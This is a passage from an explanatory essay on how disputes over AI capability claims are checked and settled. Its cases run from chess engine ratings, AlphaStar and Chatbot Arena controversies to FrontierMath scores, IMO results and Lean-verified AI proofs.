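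The organizers' choices still affect the results. In 2019 they cut one entrant, Pirarucu, from 43 processor threads to 16, and it missed a promotion that Haworth and Hernandez thought likely. They also pick openings that are less likely to end in a draw. TCEC says the person who selects them for the final uses leading programs to check whether a line is obviously drawish. Only 36 of the 100 games in the 2026 final were draws, down from 79 in spring 2019. Having fewer draws makes it easier to tell which of two very strong programs is stronger, but Lai reasonably argued that the normal starting position is the purer test of chess.

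A rating also does not carry over from one pool of programs or set of test conditions to another. *The latest CCRL update (6th December 2025)* (2025) lists independent testers' ratings for Fischer random chess, which shuffles the pieces on the back row. A program called Torch had 4090 points, Stockfish 4081 and Reckless 4077, with error margins of at least 10 points each, so their order means very little. Stockfish's win over Reckless in April 2026 implies a gap of 63 points, not 4, but the versions, openings and form of chess were all different.

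### Deep Blue and AlphaStar

Disputes about machines and human players have been harder to settle. In May 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, by two wins to one with three draws. Kasparov had won their first match the year before. He found some of the machine's moves in the second game suspiciously human, and asked for its logs and a rematch. IBM later published the logs but refused the rematch and retired the machine.

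The logs could help with the suspicion of cheating, but they couldn't show who was stronger. A score of 3½ out of 6 corresponds to a lead of 58 Elo points, which is only about 0.6 standard errors, so two equal players would often produce a similar result. Deep Blue won the match, but it would have taken a much longer one to show that it was the better player. The question stopped mattering because other chess programs kept improving until no human could compete with them.

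In January 2019 DeepMind announced that AlphaStar, its program for the video game StarCraft II, had beaten two professional players 5–0 each. StarCraft players command armies in real time, so speed matters as well as strategy. On average AlphaStar acted less often than the professionals, but critics pointed to bursts in battle that were faster and more precise than a human hand could manage. It could also see every visible part of the map at once, while a human has to move a camera. A new version that had to use the camera lost a live game to one of the two professionals, Grzegorz Komincz.

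Later that year DeepMind required AlphaStar to use the camera in every game and capped it at 22 actions in any five seconds. Under those limits it played on the public online ladder and ranked above 99.8% of players. This was a fairer test, but it showed that AlphaStar was better than nearly all ranked players, not that it could beat the best professionals. There is also no obvious answer to how fast a program should be allowed to act. In chess, TCEC could choose the hardware and let the programs play again the next season. AlphaStar never entered a standing contest of that kind, so DeepMind set the limits itself.

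### Language models in Game Arena

Google now runs Game Arena, a contest for general-purpose AI models that began in August 2025 with a chess tournament for eight language models. According to Take Take Take's *Kaggle Game Arena AI Exhibition Tournament*, the tournament was a knockout in which each match lasted up to four games and the first model to reach 2½ points advanced. Such short matches are entertaining but measure strength poorly. If no games are drawn and a single extra game settles a tie, a model that is 100 Elo points weaker than its opponent will still win the match about a quarter of the time. Game Arena's leaderboard, which gives Elo ratings, is a better guide.

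In February, Kelly (2026) announced in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* that Game Arena was adding poker and Werewolf, a game in which players must work out who is lying. At the time, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash held the top two places in both chess and Werewolf. Kelly, who works for Google DeepMind, calls Game Arena "independent", but Google DeepMind set it up with Kaggle, a data science platform that Google owns.

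There is no sign that Google fixed the results, and OpenAI's o3 won the first tournament. Fixing them would be hard because checkmate is the same for every model and people can follow the games. Google can still influence the contest by choosing the games, the prompts, the versions of rival models and when to update the rankings. IBM has the same kind of influence over the register of quantum advantage claims. A company's lead in its own contest would be more convincing if an outsider made those choices.

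### What the rules leave out

Games settle disputes well because both sides accept the rules for winning before they start. Each program plays a real opponent that makes its own moves, whereas Google's 2019 estimate that a supercomputer would need 10,000 years to match its quantum processor depended on rivals never finding a better algorithm. If the loser blames the conditions, the two sides can change them and play again, usually at modest cost. Elo ratings lose much of this advantage when they rank chatbots by human votes, because no rule like checkmate determines which answer wins.

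The rules of a game do not limit how much computing power goes into training a program. AlphaZero's "four hours" of learning, for example, needed 5,000 TPUs just to generate practice games. The rules also do not settle whose work a program is. A forum user complained about this in a thread titled *TCEC has no rules regarding engine uniqueness or data training*.

A rating also doesn't show which part of a system earned it. In October 2026, researchers at Princeton released Queen, a language model that plays chess and explains its moves. Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo* (2026) reports that Queen is rated 2697, about the level of a strong grandmaster. Queen contains a network taken from Leela Chess Zero, which is rated 2987 on its own. Without that network, the remaining language model lost all 32 of its games and received a rating of 514. The 514 rests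 on an assumption by whoever calculated it, because the Elo formula gives no finite rating to a player who loses every game. Queen does play at 2697, but anyone who took that rating as a measure of how well language models reason about chess would be badly misled.

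## Why do language-model scores disagree, and who corrects them?

The website Chatbot Arena ranks language models by popular vote. A visitor types a prompt, reads replies from two unnamed models and votes for one. LMArena, the group of Berkeley researchers that ran the site, turned the votes into scores much like Elo ratings.

When Meta released its Llama 4 models on April 5, 2025, it announced that one of them, Maverick, had scored 1417 in the Arena. That score put it in second place, above OpenAI's GPT-4o and just below Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* reports that testers then noticed that the version in the Arena differed from the one they could download.

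### Llama 4 in the Arena

Meta had disclosed this in fine print. A Verge report, reproduced in the AI Incident Database, quotes Meta describing the entrant as an "experimental chat version". Two days after the release, LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customized the model to appeal to human voters.

LMArena also published more than 2,000 of the model's contests. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that the model's answers in them were long and heavily formatted, with many emoticons. When LMArena adjusted statistically for length and formatting, the model fell from second place to fifth. By April 12 LMArena had tested the downloadable version, which ranked 32nd. Many scores on the leaderboard were close together, so a fall of 30 places exaggerates the difference in quality. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* ranks the downloadable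 version 15th of 101 models at launch, on an index that combines many benchmarks.

Within a week, users found the problem and LMArena measured it. The news reached Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. In The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*, Yann LeCun says that Meta's team had used different models for different benchmarks, and that Zuckerberg "basically lost confidence in everyone who was involved". Readers of Meta's launch post had to find the new ranking on LMArena's site or in the technology press.

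LMArena was partly at fault. LMSYS (2024), the research group that started the Arena, had promised to list only models that outsiders could use, which excluded the experimental Maverick. The rules are now stricter. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), published under LMArena's new name, requires developers that want a score listed before a model's release to confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one they will release. If the two models differ, Arena removes the score.

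Some of the low scores that week were unfair to Meta. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, had been rejecting multiple-choice answers phrased as "The best answer is A". It fixed the mistake in a couple of days, which raised the smaller Llama 4 model, Scout, from 36 to 43 on its index and Maverick from 49 to 50.

### The Leaderboard Illusion

At the end of that month, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) alleged a broader problem with LMArena. It examined about two million Arena contests involving 243 models from 42 developers. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, whose models compete in the Arena. They began the study after noticing that one of their own models appeared less often than its rivals.

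Their evidence of private testing came from a smaller sample of 5,864 contests, collected between January and March 2025. In each, they asked the models who had made them, which automatically cancels the vote. In March alone, 27 unreleased models named Meta as their maker. Google had 10 over the whole period, and academic labs had none. The method is imperfect, since some of LMArena's own experimental systems identified themselves as ChatGPT, but LMArena did not dispute the 27 in its reply. The count excludes 16 more Meta models on a separate image leaderboard.

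LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* takes up the main claims one by one:

| Claim by Singh and colleagues | LMArena's reply | Where it stands |
|---|---|---|
| Private testing can add 100 points to a score. | The simulation behind this used arbitrary numbers. The real effect is about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. | The revised paper says about 50 points for 20 variants, but one summary box still says 100 points for 10. |
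| Two identical models got different scores. | The difference was within the margin of error, which the paper omitted. | The revised paper gives the margins. |
| A few large developers had privileges under an unstated policy. | The policy had been public since March 2024. Any developer can test as many models as capacity allows, and Cohere had tested nine since January. | LMArena's policy now states that developers may test several variants. |
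| Open models received little of the data. | They had 40.9%, not 8.8%. | The paper gives 8.9% for fully open-source models and 29.7% for other models with downloadable weights, or 38.6% together. |
| Training on Arena data can improve performance by 112%. | The test was Arena-Hard, a fixed set of 500 prompts with an AI judge, not the Arena. | The paper's abstract does specify Arena-Hard. |
| LMArena had quietly stopped using 205 models. | It would mark retired models clearly. | A public list has existed since June 2025. |

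On the third claim, both sides were partly right. LMArena had published rules for testing unreleased models, but they evidently did not make clear that developers could test several variants, since LMArena promised in its reply to "explicitly state" this. LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy* included the statement by June.

Critics at Cohere also revised their figures for Google's private tests after publication, according to The Logic, a Canadian business publication. The NeurIPS conference later published a version of *The Leaderboard Illusion* whose abstract names no companies but still reports that one developer tested 27 variants.

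### The best of 27

The argument about points matters most, because it concerns how far a reader should discount a high score. Suppose a developer submits 27 variants that are all equally good, and the votes measure each one with a standard error of 10 points. Some variants will score too high by luck and others too low. If the errors follow a bell curve, the best of *N* variants can expect a score of

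$$\text{best score} \approx \text{true score} + m_N \times \text{standard error}$$

where *m* is 0.56 for two variants, 1.54 for ten, 2.00 for 27 and 2.25 for 50. The best of the 27 will therefore appear about 20 points too high, although the developer has improved nothing. Going from 27 variants to 50 would add only two or three points more.

Singh and colleagues calculate that the standard error after *n* votes is about 347/√*n*, or 10 points after roughly 1,200 votes. After 3,000 votes the error is 6.3 points, and the best of 50 equally good variants would appear about 14 points too high. LMArena's simulation gave 11 points and Singh and colleagues get 18, so the two sides' estimates for equally good variants were fairly close. They differ partly because Singh and colleagues use an approximation for *m* that is too high for small groups.

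The larger figure of 50 points comes from assuming that the variants differ in quality. *Feedback on Figure 7*, LMArena's technical reply to the original simulation, objects that picking a model that really is better is not a bias, because benchmarks exist partly to find the best model. The arithmetic mostly supports LMArena. If the 27 true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points and each measurement has an error of 6.3, the best variant will score about 42 points above the average, with about 38 of those points coming from real quality and 4 from luck.

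They are real only in the sense that Arena voters prefer that variant, perhaps for its emoticons. If the developer releases a different model, as Meta did, its customers get none of the advantage. Private testing can also mislead people who compare developers. In another simulation, Singh and colleagues showed that a weaker family of models can overtake a stronger one if its developer submits many variants and the other developer submits only one.

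The test with identical models shows how each side could be right. Cohere entered the same small model twice and got scores of 1052 and 1069, each with a margin of error of about 20 points. The difference is about 1.1 standard errors, so LMArena was correct that the scores were statistically compatible. But four other models ranked between them, so a developer allowed to publish only the higher score would have passed all four by luck. Cohere also entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between. That difference is about 2.2 standard errors, so it is probably at least partly real.

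New votes reduce the effect of luck on a score. If Arena pools old and new votes, a 20-point overestimate based on 1,200 votes would shrink to 7.5 points after 2,000 more. LMArena initially promised to label a score provisional only when a developer had tested more than ten models in parallel. Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, treats the score of any anonymously tested model as preliminary until the model has received enough new votes after release.

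Arena has not adopted the critics' main proposals, which were to publish every private score and to limit the number of variants, perhaps to three at a time. It still gives developers the results for unreleased models privately, and they can still withdraw those models. In *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, the programmer and blogger Willison (2025) complained that LMArena's first response skipped this issue. LMArena had answered that it published scores only for models that developers released, but that had not been true of Maverick three weeks earlier. Willison suggested adding a footnote to each top score with the number of variants the developer had tried and their scores. This would take almost no effort and would let readers make the correction themselves.

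### Who gets the votes

Singh and colleagues also found that some models appeared far more often than others. On its busiest day in the sample, one Google model took part in 52 of 152 contests, or 34%. The highest figure for Reka, a startup, was 5 of 151, or 3%. Picking each company's busiest day favors companies with many models, just as picking the best of 27 scores does, but luck cannot explain a tenfold difference.

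LMArena answered that it showed the best models more often because visitors liked using them. Being shown more often does not in itself raise a model's score. More votes make the score more precise, and LMArena says it reweights the votes to correct for unequal sampling. The advantage comes from the data, because developers that serve their own models see every prompt those models receive. Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the Arena's data.

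To test how much such data could help, the researchers trained three copies of a small Cohere model, with Arena conversations making up 0%, 30% and 70% of the training mix. Against a fixed opponent on Arena-Hard, the copies won 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9% of comparisons, respectively. Their scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, were 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%, so the models trained on Arena data had learned what Arena users ask and like without becoming more knowledgeable. The experiment did not test the models in the Arena itself, as LMArena correctly points out, but Singh and colleagues cite a 98.6% correlation between Arena-Hard results and Arena rankings, so some benefit there is likely.

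Retiring models can distort the rankings in a different way. An old model's score reflects the prompts people wrote while it was active, and the prompts change. Russian prompts, for instance, rose from 1% of the total in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. Singh and colleagues simulated four models over 2,000 contests in which the mix of tasks changed halfway through. When they retired one model at the halfway point, the order of the other three changed. In a second simulation, each of seven models faced only some of the others, and four were ranked incorrectly. The researchers chose the win rates in both simulations, so they show that such errors can happen, but not how large the errors were on the real leaderboard.

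### Grok 3 and the 64 attempts

Arena scores at least come from one site with one set of rules, but launch announcements often compare scores based on different numbers of attempts. When xAI compared Grok 3 with OpenAI's o3-mini on a mathematics exam, it used Grok 3's most common answer from 64 attempts at each problem. An OpenAI employee objected on X. With one attempt per problem, Grok 3 scored lower than o3-mini.

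Taking the most common of 64 answers helps when a model's wrong answers vary. A model that gets a problem right 40% of the time will average 0.4 points on it with one attempt. With 64, it will almost certainly earn the full point if its wrong answers are nearly all different, but will usually earn nothing if it gives the same wrong answer half the time. The vote therefore measures something useful, but different from accuracy on a single attempt. Data Phoenix reports that voting changed the order of xAI's own models. The smaller Grok 3 mini beat Grok 3 by 82 to 77.3 with one attempt, but lost by 90.8 to 93.3 with 64.

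A rival was able to make this correction without a new experiment because xAI itself had published the single-attempt scores. The correction fixed the comparison but did not prove that o3-mini was better at mathematics. The exam has only 30 problems, so o3-mini's lead of about 9 percentage points amounts to fewer than three problems.

### Two scores for o3

The same problem of test conditions took much longer to sort out on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch AI built with more than 60 mathematicians. On December 20, 2024, OpenAI announced that its unreleased model o3 had solved 25.2% of them, when no earlier model had solved more than 2%. Epoch's own result, about 10%, came almost four months later, on April 18, 2025 (Crouse, 2025, *OpenAI's o3*).

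BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower* points out that OpenAI had also published a lower score in December that matched Epoch's. The higher score probably came from a version with more computing power than customers received. Epoch suggested that OpenAI might also have used a better harness or a different subset of the problems. Epoch also ran its test on an updated version of FrontierMath.

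The smaller o3-mini also showed a gap. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* gives OpenAI's score for it as 32%, while Epoch got 11%. Elliot Glazer, a mathematician at Epoch, wrote that Epoch did not know what the higher scores meant and was "pretty sure" that no publicly available method could reproduce them. A customer should therefore have expected a score near the lower figure, though the higher one may have been an honest report of what OpenAI could do with its own equipment.

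Epoch published its o3 result within days of the model's public release, so nearly all of the delay came from waiting for access. By the time of the correction, people had been repeating the 25% figure for four months, and newer OpenAI models already scored higher on the test than o3.

### OpenAI's own exam questions

OpenAI had also paid for FrontierMath. The Decoder reports that an agreement prevented Epoch from revealing this until OpenAI announced o3. Epoch mentioned it that day in a footnote to the fifth version of its paper. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* later explained that OpenAI had commissioned 300 questions and owned them. OpenAI had the problems and solutions for all but 50, which Epoch held back.

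None of this shows that OpenAI trained o3 on the questions. But a developer that can read a test can learn which skills to work on, even without training on the questions, and OpenAI's competitors did not have that chance. When Epoch first published the benchmark, it should have said who owned the questions.

The 50 held-out questions offer a partial check. Suppose o3's true level was 10% and prior access had raised its score on the other 250 questions to 25%. The standard error of the difference between the two groups would be

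$$\sqrt{\frac{0.10 \times 0.90}{50} + \frac{0.25 \times 0.75}{250}} \approx 5 \text{ points}$$

so the 15-point gap would be about three standard errors, large enough to detect if the two groups were equally difficult. A 5-point boost would be only about one standard error and would probably escape notice. A bigger held-out set would make the check much more useful.

### Was the test in the training data?

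Contamination is harder to prove than the other problems because outsiders seldom see a model's training data. When Llama 4 came out, critics accused Meta of having trained it on benchmark questions, which nobody outside the company could settle without that data. Ahmad Al-Dahle, who ran Meta's generative AI group, replied that this was "simply not true and we would never do that". He blamed the uneven results on services that had not yet set the models up properly. LeCun later admitted that Meta had used a different model for each benchmark, but this does not contradict the denial because it does not involve training on the answers.

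Contamination can also happen by accident. As heise online notes, developers train models on nearly everything they can collect, and that often includes published tests.

The Arena should be safer than a fixed test because visitors keep writing new prompts, but some prompts recur. Singh and colleagues looked at 197,217 single-question conversations that Cohere's models had received through the Arena. Of the prompts from December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January, or 9% counting close matches. A developer with a month of Arena data therefore has some of the next month's questions. This is a small advantage compared with having a fixed test and its answers, and it cannot by itself explain a jump like Maverick's.

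### Kimi K3's 35 benchmarks

The table of benchmark scores that a developer publishes with a new model can mislead even if every score is accurate. On July 16, 2026, the Chinese developer Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, a model with downloadable weights, along with its results on 35 benchmarks. By Moonshot's figures, Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12. People began to ask whether China had caught up with the United States.

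The pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, counted 12 vision tests on the list, 12 tests of acting as an agent, eight of coding and three of knowledge and reasoning. The list had no tests of long documents, cybersecurity, biology or how efficiently the model reasons, and very little serious mathematics. Winning 19 of 35 against GPT-5.6 Sol is also about what one would expect if the two models were equally good, and a slightly different choice of tests could have reversed the result.

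Independent results came quickly, and some supported Moonshot:

| Test | Who ran it | Result for Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index | Artificial Analysis | Third, behind Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol |
| WebDev Arena (building web pages) | Arena | First |
| FrontierMath, preliminary | Epoch AI | Behind GPT-5.2 Pro, a seven-month-old model |

The first two were available within about a day. Epoch's result arrived while scaling01 was still writing, and was in an area that Moonshot's table had barely covered. These runs corrected the impression the table gave of the model as a whole. They did not establish whether its 35 scores were accurate, because none of them repeated the whole table.

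One way to measure how far Kimi K3 trailed American models is by how long ago they reached the same score, but the result depends on the index. On the Artificial Analysis index, scaling01 puts the gap at about a month and a half. But agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58% of that index, and Kimi K3 is good at both. Epoch's index uses all the available scores to estimate how hard each benchmark is and how capable each model is. Epoch had not yet rated Kimi K3, so scaling01 calculated a preliminary score of 155.5, compared with 160 for Fable 5. That implies a gap of about five months.

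The five-month figure is not fully independent, because the calculation used some of Moonshot's own scores along with Epoch's, and its margin of error is fairly wide. It is still probably the better guide to general ability, since it depends less on which skills the tests emphasize. The US government, which runs its own tests of Chinese models through CAISI, would want to know which kind of gap it was measuring. For a company choosing a coding assistant, the month-and-a-half figure may be more accurate.

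## Can an exam board or a proof checker end the argument?

Developers can raise a benchmark score by choosing the harness, the number of attempts or the models they compare. An exam marked by outsiders removes some of those choices. In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that one of its models had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high school students. Both reported a score of 35 out of 42, but they still argued about the results.

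### Two gold medals, one of them official

The Olympiad sets six problems worth seven points each, and contestants write out full proofs. According to Willison (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, both models solved the first five problems and failed the sixth, on which only 6 of 630 students earned full marks. Neither model used tools or the internet. The cutoff for gold that year was exactly 35, so either model would have received silver if it had lost one point.

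Google had entered officially, so the Olympiad's coordinators graded its model's answers by the criteria they use for students and certified the result. OpenAI gave the problems to its own model without entering and asked three former medallists to grade the answers independently. All three agreed on the scores. DeepMind researcher Thang Luong objected that these graders had not used the Olympiad's official guidelines, so nobody could verify OpenAI's claim to a medal (Jackson, 2025, *Google DeepMind Achieves Gold-Level Math Olympiad Performance, Matching OpenAI*).

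Luong's objection to the procedure was reasonable, because OpenAI had no points to spare and the guidelines determine whether a small gap in a proof loses a point. But he did not point to a mistake, and OpenAI published its model's proofs, so any capable mathematician could grade them again. OpenAI's score was therefore probably right, although only Google could say that the Olympiad had awarded its score. OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said the organizers had invited the company to a version of the contest in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. OpenAI declined because it was working on reasoning in ordinary language, and Brown said nobody had offered it an official contest for proofs written that way.

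The companies also disagreed about timing. OpenAI announced its result on a Saturday, hours after the award ceremony, and Google waited until Monday. DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, said the Olympiad's board had asked all AI labs to wait until independent experts had verified the results and the students had received their acclaim. Brown replied that a board member had asked OpenAI to wait only until after the ceremony. Jackson found accounts of a required delay ranging from a week to ten days. Both companies may have been telling the truth, since the organizers could easily have given an official entrant and an outsider different instructions. A written rule published in advance would have prevented this disagreement.

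The equal scores also did not prove that the two systems were equally capable. Google had given its model a collection of good solutions and some hints on Olympiad problems, while OpenAI said it had not optimized its model for the contest. The coordinators who graded the answers could not tell from them how much preparation or computing power had gone into each.

### Ten Erdős problems

Three months later, in October 2025, OpenAI executive Kevin Weil wrote on X that GPT-5 had solved ten previously unsolved Erdős problems, a claim no examiner had checked. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left behind hundreds of problems, and the British mathematician Thomas Bloom keeps a website that lists them and marks each as open or solved. Bloom replied that "open" on the site meant only that he did not know of a solution. GPT-5 had found solutions that other people had already published, as RoboRhythms'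 *OpenAI Cracked an 80 Year Erdos Conjecture in May 2026* (2026) recounts, and Weil deleted the post.

Checking the ten proofs would not have exposed this mistake, because the question was whether they were new. Finding it required someone who knew the list and how it was made. When OpenAI announced in May 2026 that a model had disproved an 80-year-old Erdős conjecture, Bloom was one of the mathematicians who verified the result.

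### How Lean checks a proof

Human graders can also miss errors in a proof. A celebrated algorithm by László Babai, for deciding whether two networks have the same structure, stood for 14 months before another mathematician found a serious error in it. Lean is meant to prevent this. It works like this:

1. Someone writes the theorem's statement in Lean.
2. A person or an AI model writes a proof, using whatever methods they like.
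3. Lean expands the proof into a long chain of elementary steps.
4. A small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules of logic. If any step fails, the kernel rejects the proof.

Only the proof checker's kernel has to be trustworthy, so the check is just as good when the proof comes from a company with a strong motive to exaggerate. Until recently, the difficulty was the labor of writing proofs that a computer can check. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) estimates that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took 20 years of human work. In September 2026, Anthropic announced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that AI had written in 11 days.

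People still have to check several things themselves. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard sets out four questions to ask about any AI-written Lean proof, and begins with whether the formal statement matches the theorem in the paper. Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, might seem to need only this:

$$\text{for all natural numbers } a, b, c, n \text{ with } n \ge 3: \quad a^n + b^n \neq c^n$$

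But 0 is a natural number in Lean, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. This slip is fairly harmless, since nobody could prove the statement and the failure would reveal the problem. A slip that makes a theorem easier than intended is more dangerous, because Lean will accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem.

Sometimes the formal theorem is openly different from the paper's main result. OpenAI released hundreds of AI-written mathematics papers in October 2026. Buzzard found that for about 38 of the 290 theorems that came with Lean code, the code did not state the paper's main result. One of those papers proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its main Lean theorem is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never said the code covered everything, but a reader who saw Lean code attached to a paper could easily have assumed it did.

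Some statements are also long. To state the classification of finite simple groups, a catalog of the basic building blocks of symmetry, the company Axiom needed about 5,600 lines of definitions beyond those experts had already checked. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of the catalog's exceptional members. The strongest evidence that the statement was right was that Axiom's system had proved it.

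A reader must also check the axioms, the assumptions a proof may use without proving them. Lean normally allows three. One lets a proof treat two statements as equal if each implies the other, another lets it pick an element from any nonempty collection, and the third covers grouping equivalent objects. An author can add more, including false ones. Lean also has a command, "sorry", that stands in for a missing proof. *The Math Is Haunted* (Abramov, 2025) shows that it can stand in for the proof of any statement. Another command lists every axiom behind a theorem, which reveals both added axioms and uses of "sorry".

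Finally, the kernel itself may contain a mistake. Lean's developers published an account of one in August 2026. The remedy is to run the same proof through checkers written by different people, because those checkers are unlikely to share a bug.

### The Riemann hypothesis, checked in a day

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had found the proof with Anthropic's model Claude, and it ran to 17 million lines of Lean, far too many for anyone to read.

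The formal statement is short. It concerns the points *s* at which the zeta function equals zero:

$$\zeta(s) = 0, \quad s \neq -2, -4, -6, \dots, \quad s \neq 1 \quad \Rightarrow \quad \text{Re}(s) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

Alpöge could not have tailored this statement to suit the proof, because it was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of nearly 300,000 theorems, where experts had examined it. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, kept a public log of the checks on the first day, *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026):

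| Check | Result | Finished on November 20 (UTC) |
|---|---|---|
| Compile all 175,187 files | No errors | 16:43 |
| Run every file through Lean's kernel again | No rejections | About 18:17 |
| Check the whole proof with nanoda, an independent kernel | Accepted | 19:05 |
| Check the whole proof with con-leche, another independent kernel | Accepted | 21:19 |
| Compare the proved theorem with Mathlib's statement | Match | 21:19 |
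| Check every file with lean4lean, a third independent checker | Accepted | About 21:55 |

The proof used only the three standard axioms. Sutherland ran the checks with Claude Code, a tool from Alpöge's employer, which would be a concern if the log were the only evidence. But dozens of other people also compiled the files and obtained an identical copy of the raw proof. Anyone whose computer has about 50 gigabytes of memory can repeat the fastest check in a few minutes.

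By the next afternoon, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) had declared "full confidence" in the proof. It goes through the four questions Buzzard had posed nine days earlier. It also addresses the worry that Lean's own logic might be flawed. Two of the checkers come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false theorem, as long as ordinary set theory is sound. By contrast, *Nature* took 15 months to publish one physicist's objections to Microsoft's quantum chip data, and that exchange left the main question open.

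KIberblick's *Lean-Community bestätigt den Riemann-Beweis* (2026) points out that nobody had yet understood the proof. Mathematicians could safely use the theorem from then on, but they still had to extract whatever new ideas the proof's 17 million lines contained.

### Rival labs with the same theorem

Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI published proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem, about four hours apart. The theorem is that some polynomials that are easy to describe have no efficient formula or circuit of additions and multiplications. Both proofs came with Lean versions. 张 (2026) reports in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* that the proofs share some ideas but differ at key points.

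Neither company could dispute the other's theorem, because both had just proved it. The formal proofs do not establish which company found it first. Anthropic published first, but a company can withhold a result for weeks, and outsiders cannot tell when its computers produced it.

Proofs that the Exponential Time Hypothesis is false had appeared in much the same way on October 26. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, a puzzle with *n* on-off switches and a list of conditions, each involving three of them. The task is to find out whether any setting of the switches meets every condition. Trying them all takes 2^*n* attempts. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999 that every method needs at least 2^(*cn*) steps for some fixed number *c* above zero. OpenAI and Anthropic both found an algorithm that takes

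$$2^{O\left(n \cdot \frac{\log\log n}{\sqrt{\log n}}\right)} \text{ steps}$$

The fraction shrinks toward zero as *n* grows, so the running time eventually falls below 2^(*cn*) for any *c*. Each company says its model found the algorithm on October 16.

Both companies told the journal *Science* that Lean had formally verified their results. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) compares that statement with the documents in the two labs' public repositories:

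| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Fraction in the paper | log log n / √log n | log log n / √log n |
| Fraction in the Lean proof | (log log n)² / √log n | Same as the paper |
| Who the lab says compared the Lean statement with the paper | No one named | AI models |
| Outside reviewers the lab arranged | Impagliazzo, Paturi and Ryan Williams | None |

OpenAI's Lean proof therefore covers a somewhat slower algorithm than the one in its paper. The slower algorithm still refutes the hypothesis because its fraction also shrinks to zero. OpenAI's documentation discloses the difference.

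Both labs' Lean proofs also counted steps on a simplified theoretical machine, while the papers described an ordinary computer. Carlos Toledo, an independent programmer, noticed this on the day of the announcement. By November 6 he had reported machine-checked proofs, written by Claude, that connected the two models for both labs. Lean checks Claude's steps as strictly as anyone else's, but a person still has to read the definitions. Stefan Szeider, a computer scientist, did so for OpenAI's statement and found that it correctly expressed the intended result, with the weaker bound.

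Understanding the proofs took longer than checking them. OpenAI recruited Williams, an MIT computer scientist, who brought in the two originators of the hypothesis. The three took no payment, signed no confidentiality agreement, and warned that their involvement "should not be taken as certification". Impagliazzo called the first version OpenAI sent them "completely unreadable", and a team spent ten days rewriting it. The reviewers had published no report by late November, but Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had posted proofs designed to be simple within two days of the announcement, according to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). A month after that, Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, pointed readers to a simpler one.

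### A true theorem with no practical use

A news reader could easily have misunderstood what the refutation meant. 许 (2026), in *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设*, correctly explains that practical problems in chip design, scheduling and cryptography can be turned into 3-SAT, but the new algorithm does not help with any of them.

*OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* (Szeider, 2026) calculates from OpenAI's paper that the algorithm just tries every setting unless the puzzle has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses. The observable universe has about 2^266 atoms. The running-time formula doesn't show this threshold because its *O* notation leaves out constant factors. If those factors are ignored, the formula would suggest an advantage for puzzles with more than 65,536 variables.

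The theorem still matters to researchers because more than 800 papers, by Anthropic's count, assume the hypothesis or a stronger one, and their conclusions about which problems are hard now need other support. Officials can safely be told that the refutation does not threaten encryption, but that answer came from Szeider's calculation rather than from Lean.

People also disagreed about the value of the whole October release, and no checker can resolve that because the disagreement is about what mathematics is for. The Association for Human Mathematics condemned the release, complaining that mathematicians "did not ask for this work to be done". Scott Aaronson, the computer scientist who had commented on Google's quantum claim, found this absurd. He knew of no direct practical use for the results but expected some to follow once people understood the ideas (Aaronson, 2026, *The Mathocalypse*).

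### The quarrel over Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. One of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth a million dollars, is whether a smooth flow can develop a singularity, a point where the velocity becomes infinite in a finite time. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that it can, if a smooth external force acts on the fluid. Its system used about 10,000 AI agents for 88 hours, and the version for Lean, a proof checker, took another 17 hours, according to TVP World's *OpenAI claims AI solved a Millennium Prize math problem*.

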